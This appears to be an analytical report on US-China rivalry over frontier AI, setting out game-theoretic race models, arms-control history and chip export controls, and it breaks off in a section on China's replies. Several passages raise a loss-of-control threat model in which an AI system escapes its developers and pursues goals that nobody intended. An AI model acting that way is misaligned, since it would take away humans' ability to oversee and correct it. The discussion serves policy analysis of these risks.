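# US-China competition over frontier AI, arms control and planetary institutions

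## What is a coordination problem between great powers?

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries compete to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national strength. Researchers in both countries warn that some of the dangers would cross borders. Each government might therefore gain from an agreement to slow down or rule out certain uses, as long as the other kept to it, but no higher authority can make sure that either does. Political scientists studied such agreements for decades before AI mattered to governments, mostly in relation to nuclear weapons, and much of the vocabulary of today's debate comes from their work.

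A coordination problem, in the broad sense, arises when several parties would all do better by acting together but may fail to, because each decides separately and none can be sure what the others will do. Inside a country, the state can often solve it by law. A government that wants to stop fishing boats from emptying a bay, for example, can set a quota and fine the boats that exceed it. Great powers cannot solve their coordination problems this way, because each is strong enough that no other state or body can reliably force it to keep its word. This is the feature of great powers that matters most for agreements, though scholars still argue over what defines one. The term "great power" dates from the settlement after the Napoleonic Wars, and proposed criteria range from population and wealth to recognition by other states.

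### Agreements that nobody can enforce

International courts exist, and the United Nations Security Council has the task of keeping the peace, but the Council cannot police its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It can act only with their consent, as *Power, Procedures and Periphery*, a study of the Council during the war in Ukraine, points out.

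International courts have done little better at constraining great powers. The Inquirer's *Do great powers comply with arbitral rulings?* reviews how nuclear-armed states treat adverse rulings, starting with the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling against the United States over the mining of Nicaragua's waters. In July 2016 a tribunal in The Hague ruled against China over the South China Sea, and Beijing rejected the decision. The political scientist Graham Allison had predicted this a day earlier in *Of Course China, Like All Great Powers, Will Ignore an International Legal Verdict* (2016). He argued that Beijing was following well-established precedent, because no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted a ruling that, in its own view, infringed its sovereignty or security. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* replied that this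 argument makes defiance look normal, and that small countries can gain the advantage in the end. The article may be right about the long-run consequences of defiance, but it doesn't identify anyone who could compel a great power to comply.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Russia, China and the United States as seemingly willing to abandon the prohibition on the use of force. It cited Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory, China's construction of military facilities on contested reefs, and President Trump's refusal to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force.

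Coordination between great powers depends on agreements that each party would keep out of self-interest alone. Usually the strongest reason to keep one is how the other side would respond to a violation. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's analysis of a possible pause in frontier AI, Gan (2026) writes that restraint by one country leaves it exposed while restraint by both benefits both, and that the agreement holds only while each still has time to answer a secret advance by the other, which arms controllers call a breakout. To answer a breakout, a country must be able to detect it through verification, early enough to act before the advance becomes decisive. Gan calls the time available to respond the response window.

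### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has two simple models of how rivals end up racing even though both would be better off holding back.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing wins an advantage if the rival holds back and avoids falling behind if the rival races. So both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In a trust game, mutual restraint is each side's first choice, and a side races only because it expects the other to. Scholars usually call this game a stag hunt, after an example from Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

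Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, brought both games into the study of arms. From one side's point of view, with 1 as the best outcome and 4 as the worst, the preferences run as follows:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| This side races, the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 3 | 3 |
| This side holds back, the other races | 4 | 4 |

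The two games differ only in the order of each side's top two outcomes, but that difference determines what an agreement has to achieve. In a trust game, good evidence that the other side is holding back is enough, because neither side wants to cheat a partner who is doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence makes cheating more tempting, so the terms have to make cheating unprofitable. Jervis notes that racing is the only rational choice in a single round, but not if the rounds continue indefinitely, since a side that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow.

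Cooperation can fail even in a trust game such as the stag hunt. One hunter may doubt that another understands the plan or can resist chasing a passing rabbit, and voicing that doubt makes everyone else more likely to abandon the hunt. States also face the problem that leaders who sincerely want restraint cannot bind their successors to it.

Officials have reasoned in these terms without drawing on theory. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, while Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain. The memorandum recommended building and, as Jervis observes, never mentioned the possibility that neither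 side would build.

Of the four outcomes, Jervis gives most weight to the last row of the table, which shows how badly a state is hurt if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single surprise would ruin has to move early, which alarms everyone else. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was mainly about whether the country could survive falling behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought it was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

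*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that theorists should instead model how parties enforce agreements without a higher authority. Gan attempts this by including monitoring costs and secret advances in the analysis. The two games are still useful for sorting claims, because someone who says that China "would cheat anyway" is describing a different game from someone who says that China "would stop if we did".

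### The security dilemma

Rivals can also frighten each other without meaning to, through a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but navies can be used for attack as well as defence. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade or isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring anyone nearer to Berlin. The political scientist Robert Jervis judged Grey half right, because the Germans knew that in any quarrel their colonies and trade were vulnerable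 to the British navy.

An arms race occurs when rivals expand their capabilities largely in response to each other. Fear alone can drive one, though other causes may contribute. Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* compares two accounts of how wars start. In the first, threats and counter-threats escalate into a war that nobody wanted, and 1914 is the usual example. In the second, a state fails to deter an aggressor, as when Britain conciliated Germany in the 1930s. The remedies conflict because reassurance calms a frightened rival but emboldens an aggressive one. Much of the disagreement over how to deal with China, or in Beijing over how to deal with the United States, is about whether the rival is frightened or aggressive.

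Chinese scholars have applied the idea to military AI. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describe two militaries that fear falling behind, see each other's deployments as pressure and respond with their own, until they "win the race but lose security." One contributor, Qi Haotian, thinks the problem goes beyond a security dilemma because both sides hope to use the new technology to shift the balance in their favour, not just to preserve what they have. If he is right, reassurance alone will not be enough to solve it.

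### What arms control is for

The standard definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), in which the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin described it as cooperation between potential enemies over their military forces, in pursuit of shared interests. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes those interests: avoiding a war that neither side wants, minimising the costs and risks of the competition, and curtailing the violence if war comes anyway.

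In the late 1950s, Jervis recalls, an American who claimed that the country shared interests with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on Communism, and most people thought disarmament and military policy were opposites. Schelling and Halperin held that the two served the same end. If whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage, even a peaceful state may attack simply because it expects to be attacked. Both sides are safer if neither can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise strike, so each has some reason to want its enemy's forces well protected. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) therefore treated the power to retaliate as something to make more secure and less prone to accident, and noted that this kind of arms control need not involve disarmament.

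The definition therefore covers agreements with quite different aims, and three of these are easy to confuse.

An agreement can limit a capability by capping what each side has, such as missiles or, for AI, the compute (chips, data centres and electricity) used to train a system.

Cooperation can instead limit how states use a capability without removing it. Germany and the Western Allies refrained from using poison gas against each other's forces in the Second World War, which Jervis cites as cooperation in the midst of intense conflict. Similarly, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans must always control nuclear weapons, a principle that restricts one use of AI without slowing the technology.

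An agreement can also be limited to avoiding accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement on the risk of accidental nuclear war in 1971, but neither step removed any weapons. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures.

Some of these aims are harder to secure than others. Accident prevention is close to a trust game, because hardly anyone gains by sabotaging a hotline. A cap on capability is more like a prisoner's dilemma, because the side that secretly exceeds it may come out ahead, so inspectors must be able to detect a breach in time. Agreement on a hotline therefore does not show that two governments could agree on a cap. A ban on a use can be even harder to check in advance, because the first clear sign of a breach may be the banned use itself.

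### Planetary problems and the bodies that might govern them

Some problems cannot be solved by an agreement between two governments. Blake and Gilman's *Governing In The Planetary Age* uses the word "planetary" for issues and processes that span the Earth and transcend nation-states, and its main examples are carbon dioxide and viruses. The practical test is whether the harm crosses borders no matter who causes it. A tariff dispute fails this test because the states involved can settle it themselves. AI passes only in part. A pathogen designed with the help of AI would spread regardless of where it began, and so might the damage from a system that had escaped its developers' control. A military lead built on AI, however, is a matter of ordinary rivalry, in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

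Governments have mostly dealt with common problems through intergovernmental bodies, in which states keep the last word. The Paris Agreement on climate, for example, relies on voluntary compliance. In a supranational institution, states give up the veto and accept decisions even when they disagree. As the University of Portsmouth's *Sovereignty intergovernmentalism and supranationalism* (2013) stresses, however, states must first consent to join, and real bodies fall somewhere along a range between the two types. The classic supranational case is the European Coal and Steel Community, which brought together former enemies. In May 1950, five years after the Second World War, the French statesman Robert Schuman proposed a High Authority for coal and steel whose decisions "will bind France, Germany and other member countries" (Robert Schuman Foundation, 2011). Six states signed the treaty in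 April 1951. CVCE's *The signing of the ECSC Treaty* (1997) calls the Authority's supranational character a major breakthrough, since its members did not sit as representatives of their countries.

A planetary institution would go further by holding authority over one Earth-spanning problem in its own right, rather than as an agent of national governments. Blake and Gilman want several such bodies with binding but narrow powers, not a world state. Noema's *The Third Great Decentering* mentions their "Planetary Atmospheric Steward", and they also call for a new institution to deal with risks from technology. No such body exists. In Swissnex's *Defining the Planetary with Jonathan Blake*, Blake was asked how one without an army could make states obey. He conceded that he had no easy answer and said the idea was decades or even centuries away. He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency,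 whose inspectors tag and film nuclear material inside sovereign states without military backing. The agency is a fair example of intrusive inspection, but it depends on the consent of the states it inspects, so it does not solve the problem of a great power that refuses.

### Why AI raises the problem now

AI combines these difficulties. Hospitals, factories and armies use the same general-purpose systems, so limiting the military danger would also affect the civilian economy, and neither government can count AI systems as it counts missiles. Having only two leading countries should help, since Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake. The United States and China do share some of the stake. Xiao and colleagues list AI-enabled cyberattacks, help for small groups seeking biological weapons, and loss of control over advanced systems among the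 risks that neither country can manage alone. In May 2026 the two heads of state agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. The rivalry also adds a danger, because as these systems grow more autonomous and harder to interpret, a government may find it difficult to tell a malfunction in its rival's system from a deliberate attack.

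## Why might both countries race when both would gain from restraint?

The United States and China could face either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game over AI. Which one they face depends on how much the first country to reach a powerful system would gain over the second, how likely a hasty project is to end in catastrophe, and how bad each government thinks the catastrophe would be. Modest changes in any of these can turn one game into the other. Most published models concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in these models is usually a loss of control, in which a system pursues goals nobody intended and people can no longer stop it.

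### A worked example

The following game is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. A country that races against a pausing rival always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both pause, each gets 0.5, as though each had an even chance of a safe win later. Each racer adds an independent 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both countries lose C, no matter whose project caused it.

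A country that races alone therefore wins safely 85% of the time. If both race, the chance that neither project fails is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, and each country can expect half the value of that outcome. The table gives one side's expected payoff, first as a formula and then for three values of C.

| Outcome | Expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 2.5 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
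| This side races, the other pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Both race | 0.361 − 0.278C | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| This side pauses, the other races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.45 |

If the rival pauses, racing is better than pausing when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means C is below about 2.33. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.361 − 0.278C is more than −0.15C, which means C is below about 2.83. So when C is below 2.33, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.33 and 2.83, each side does best by matching the other, which makes it a trust game. Above 2.83, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

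A C of 2.33 means that the gap between a safe loss and the catastrophe is 2.33 times the gap between a safe win and a safe loss. Anyone who is thinking of human extinction would probably put C much higher, and on these numbers would pause. A government might race anyway because it thinks that losing to its rival is nearly as bad as the catastrophe, which puts C close to zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who reason that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind. A government may also race because it doesn't believe the 15% figure. If each racer adds only a 5% risk, the same calculation gives thresholds of 9 and 9.5, so two officials who agree on how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree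 about which game they are in.

The thresholds are also lower when the winner has less of an advantage over the loser, so a milder catastrophe is enough to make both sides hold back. Suppose a safe loss is worth 0.3, because some of the benefits spread, and a mutual pause is worth 0.65, again halfway between winning and losing. Racing against a pausing rival is then the better choice only if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.65, so the lower threshold falls to about 1.33. Against a racing rival, pausing is worth 0.255 − 0.15C and racing is worth 0.470 − 0.278C, so the upper threshold falls to about 1.68.

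### How much safety would a racer give up?

Developers can also keep going while taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice with any number of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

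Each team gives up safety until a slightly better chance of winning is no longer worth the added risk. If µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, so cutting corners gains little and teams stay careful. More enmity makes them less careful. The effect of information is less obvious. When everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level equals the gap between them divided by enmity (up to the maximum of 1). If the two are neck and neck, the leader takes almost no precautions. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, cannot tell when the race is close, so they have less reason to gamble. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

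| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42% to 23%.

Extra teams sometimes make the race safer. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks with safety, so if skill matters enough, adding teams reduces the danger by making a weak team less likely to win. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

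For the United States and China, this means that inspections could do harm by showing each side how close the other is, even though in a trust game each side needs evidence that the other is holding back. Much would depend on what the inspectors reported. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race is already on and that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, so nobody in their model could decide that the prize isn't worth the risk.

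### When a pause serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the second assumption and lets two states choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which again means a 15% risk. The paper bases this figure on expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes of this severity. None of the cited survey figures isolates the risk that racing adds, so the 15% is best read as a plausible round number.

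Four variables determine the result in Roussel and colleagues' model. The first is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard. The second is the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). The third, C, is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of a safe win. The last is technological uncertainty, σ, which determines how reliably the leader wins. When σ is low, even a small lead is nearly decisive. This is how σ works in the equations, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

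Depending on these values, the two states end up in one of four "strategic worlds":

| World | Frontrunner | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the frontrunner does |
| Preemption | Races | Races |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |

The prisoner's dilemma is one form of Preemption. Subversion has no counterpart in the worked example, because it needs unequal players.

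The appendix gives a formula for each boundary. For two equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each will pause alongside a pausing rival once C reaches about 1.6, but will pause against a racing rival only once C reaches about 8.9. Values of C between these boundaries produce a trust game, and this range is far wider than the 2.33 to 2.83 in the worked example. Lowering W to 0.7 moves the boundaries to about 0.8 and 5.9, and raising σ to 0.2 moves them to about 0.8 and 2.2, so a smaller prize and a less predictable race both favour a pause.

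The band is so wide mostly because only the winner's safety level affects the risk in this model. In the worked example, a second racer nearly doubles the danger, from 15% to 28%. In this model, the risk is still 15% if both states race, and a state that drops out lowers it only to about 12%, because its reckless rival will probably win. Since joining the race adds little risk, both states can keep racing even if they dread the outcome.

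Subversion bears on a common argument for racing. As Rendall and colleagues recount, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the United States should build a healthy lead over China so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety. The model supports half of this argument, because a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning prefers to pause whatever the laggard does (with C at 2, W at 1 and σ at 0.1). But the laggard then sees a chance to overtake and races. It would join the pause only if C were above about 3.7. Rendall and colleagues also object that the plan assumes China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, Washington could intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable consequences, and an American government with a lead would use it for safety.

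Roussel and colleagues think a stable moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume, because perceptions of C are rising. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls in which most Americans see AI as a risk to humanity, and government steps such as the safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. This argument is the weakest part of the paper. The government steps all date from 2023 and 2024, and Rendall and colleagues describe the current Trump administration as showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. The polls also don't measure how Chinese leaders see the risk. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to be cautious about how the paper reads trends.

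### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) concludes that the risk of a catastrophe does not deter countries from racing, however large the catastrophe would be, whereas in all the work discussed above, a bad enough one eventually makes them hold back.

His model concerns the moment of deployment. The country that deploys AGI first is the leader and the other is the follower. V is the value of AGI to the leader, I is the cost of deploying it, π is the probability that it is safe, and D is what a catastrophe costs each country. In the simplest version the follower gets no share of the prize, so the payoffs are:

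- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A country deploys when its expected payoff from leading is higher than from following. The disaster term, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the difference between them is πV − I. The country therefore deploys once V exceeds I/π, whatever the size of D. If it deployed only when it expected to gain, it would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In this region, a country deploys although it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects following to be worse. A larger D raises the upper boundary but not the lower one, so the region grows as the disaster gets worse.

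He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive because its rival fears retaliation, so waiting is worth roughly 0. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, striking beats waiting only when πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero, so V has to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. D stays in this formula, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With π at 0.85 and I at 0.1, raising D from 3 to 30 raises the nuclear threshold from about 0.65 to 5.4, while the AGI threshold stays at 0.12.

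The two cases differ only in what happens to a country that waits. Let q be the chance of catastrophe that remains if it does. The follower's payoff is then −qD, and the threshold for going first becomes:

V = (I + (1 − π − q)D) / π

Setting q to 0 gives the nuclear formula, and setting it to 1 − π, so that waiting changes nothing, gives Tan's result. For values in between, the threshold depends on D again. If waiting cuts the risk only from 15% to 10% and D is 30, the threshold rises from 0.12 to about 1.9.

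So Tan and the other modellers disagree on a question of fact, whether one country's restraint would make the world any safer. In the worked example it does, because each racer adds its own risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint helps a little if the rival races and a great deal if the rival pauses. Tan assumes that it doesn't help at all, because the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. He contrasts his model, in which the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is a given, with a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries choose before the race begins. In the RAND model, cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage.

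That assumption is more plausible for the last weeks of a race than for the years before them, but it may be too strong even for the last weeks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a fully informed leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, so a pursuer that fell back would make the leader's system safer.

The effects of D no longer cancel if a country believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Waiting then raises the risk, and a larger D becomes a reason to hurry. If a country rates its own system 85% safe and its rival's 80%, with D at 3 and I at 0.1, the threshold falls below zero, and the country would deploy a system with no other value just to deploy first. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". Both countries can believe that their own system is the safer one. Tan also concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, since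 it would only raise estimates of D.

Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs. The first is a financial liability of twice D for anyone who deploys an unsafe system. He concedes that nobody could post so large a bond, and no regulator stands above great powers to collect it. The second is to share the prize. The closer the follower's share gets to half, the higher the threshold for early deployment, and at exactly half the reason to go first disappears. With D at 3 and the other numbers as before, a share of 45% would be enough to bring deployment into line with the two countries' joint interest. On this point, at least, Tan's model agrees with the others, since all of them predict less racing when coming second is less damaging.

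### Would winning bring decisive power?

Many advocates of racing believe that the country that comes second would lose everything. They expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for complete world domination. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of this view. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and that the leader could destroy a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent, without heavy losses. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a state with a monopoly on AI this powerful could reshape world affairs on its own terms. Both expect AI to speed up its own development (an "intelligence explosion"), so that a small lead quickly becomes a huge one.

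Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that either country's lead would get large enough for it to dominate the other. A country with very advanced AI might well overpower one with only today's systems, but the runner-up would have better systems by then. If capability grows in steps, a country might have to be at step 30 while its rival is at step 15 to dominate it. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories have to build, though this matters less as robots improve. Catching up tends to be cheaper than leading, partly because the country behind can train its models on the leader's outputs (distillation).

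The trailing country could also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the leading AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, and only level 5 would stop a determined effort by a well-resourced state. A rival facing permanent subjection might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive.

The strongest objection to these arguments is that an intelligence explosion could open a wide gap before anyone had time to copy or steal anything. Rendall and colleagues answer that such rapid development would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its systems, in which case no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason not to want an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that a leader that kept control would fail to dominate. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues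 that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures a state could use to protect its nuclear deterrent. They are less sure than Fearon and think it is very hard to predict how superintelligence would affect relations between states.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put their case in a payoff table, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and racing alone to 3 because they doubt that winning would give a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking that's true, but on these numbers a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back. It ties at 3 if the rival holds back, and it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. For a real trust game, racing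 alone must be worth less than mutual restraint. They allow in a footnote that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, which suggests one way to get there. They could also have raised the payoff for holding back alone, since their doubts about decisive advantage also make losing the race less harmful.

The rest of their argument, which does not depend on the table, is that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, by frightening it and persuading it that mutual restraint is hopeless. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they think no government is in that position. Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as the one with Rendall and the one with Roussel, so the three papers are not independent of one another.

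Nobody has yet built a system that would settle the dispute over how large the winner's advantage would be, so governments will act on what they believe. If they believe the winner takes everything, they will race whether or not they are right.

### Did past arms races end in war?

The danger in the models is a failed project, but the older fear about arms races is that they lead to war. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported on 99 disputes between states. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race (82%) but only 3 of the other 71 (4%). Critics pointed out that much of this difference came from the two world wars, which he had counted as many separate disputes between pairs of countries, and that nobody could reproduce his measure of an arms race. When Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with a different measure, war followed 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race (23%) and 9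 of 73 without one (12%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Susan Sample tried to settle the matter in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing the competing measures of arms races on the competing sets of disputes. She found a positive and significant link between arms races and escalation to war whichever she used, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. In one comparison, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8%).

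This link doesn't show that arming caused the wars. Countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm, so the dispute behind an arms race might have led to war anyway. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the relationship was direct, indirect or spurious. They wanted these tests to include more variables and more minor powers, and to rely less on military spending figures.

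By Sample's numbers, about three in four disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. None of these races was over AI, so the figures are a poor guide to the odds of war between the United States and China. Still, none of the three counts found fewer wars after arms races than without them, and fewer wars is what we would expect if arming reliably kept the peace.

The most direct route from an AI race to war would be a preventive attack by the side that was losing. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. They think such an attack is unlikely for now, because both countries have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would be much greater if one side could see that the other's systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

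### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that the players roughly know the situation they are in. Roussel and colleagues treat C as a fact rather than a belief, and acknowledge that two governments with different estimates of it, or different guesses about each other's estimates, might behave differently. Rendall and colleagues stress how hard AI is to measure. It can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so Washington and Beijing could easily disagree about who is ahead, and each might enter a crisis expecting to win.

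The models also represent each country as a single decision-maker. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, and a policy that helps a president win may be bad for the country over twenty years. Companies also have their own interests. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying behind the story of a race with China to the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

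The modellers disagree about how adding players would affect the results. Roussel and colleagues expect that with a third serious competitor, a moratorium would be stable under fewer conditions. Tan thinks his result would hold for any number of players, because the loss from a catastrophe would still appear in every player's payoff and cancel out.

The models also largely leave out time. Gan's analysis allows compute to keep growing during a pause, but in Roussel and colleagues' model each country chooses only once, which rules out the cooperation over repeated rounds that Jervis described. Their race also ends when the first country succeeds. In reality, the loser could keep going and rush to build its own system, and its mistakes could then harm even a winner that had taken every precaution.

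## Do the United States and China behave as if they are in a race?

In the simple games, a country can only press ahead or hold back, but the United States and China have put much of their effort into a third option, slowing each other down. Washington restricts the chips Chinese companies can buy, and Beijing has restricted the rare earths American factories need. Each government also cites the other's progress as a reason to keep going, which fits the usual meaning of an arms race. But both have made choices that are hard to explain if they believe whoever comes second will lose everything.

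### American controls on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, with the stated aim of hindering China's military modernisation. A second round in October 2023, described in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), covered less capable chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. BIS began judging chips by their computing power per unit of area instead of how fast they exchange data with one another. It also widened its licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch goods resold through third parties. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended BIS's control over foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

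Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. The 2023 rules banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but they didn't expressly cover data centres abroad that rented computing time to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. Malaysia alone was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

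That month the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, stood to lose sales and objected that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But it kept the existing controls on China and warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one step below its best, to approved customers in China.

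On 16 November 2026, BIS closed much of the rental route by requiring exporters to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule applies to rentals through intermediaries and to linked data centres, and chips already installed abroad can be covered if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

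American policy on AI chips tightened from 2022 to January 2025, loosened for much of 2025 and tightened again in late 2026. BIS had earlier advised companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. It credited the new rule on remote access to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split inside the government. If Washington were sure that a lead of a few months would decide everything, it would have had little reason to license H200 sales.

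### China's replies

In 2025 China put export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. The controls cut supplies to the United States and other countries. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Beijing was responding to American tariffs, so the controls are better evidence of a trade war than of an AI race. But they did show that China could also withhold something its rival needed. At the time of the September 2026 summit, shipments were still below what Washington wanted. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says both countries want "to make sure the other side cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them".

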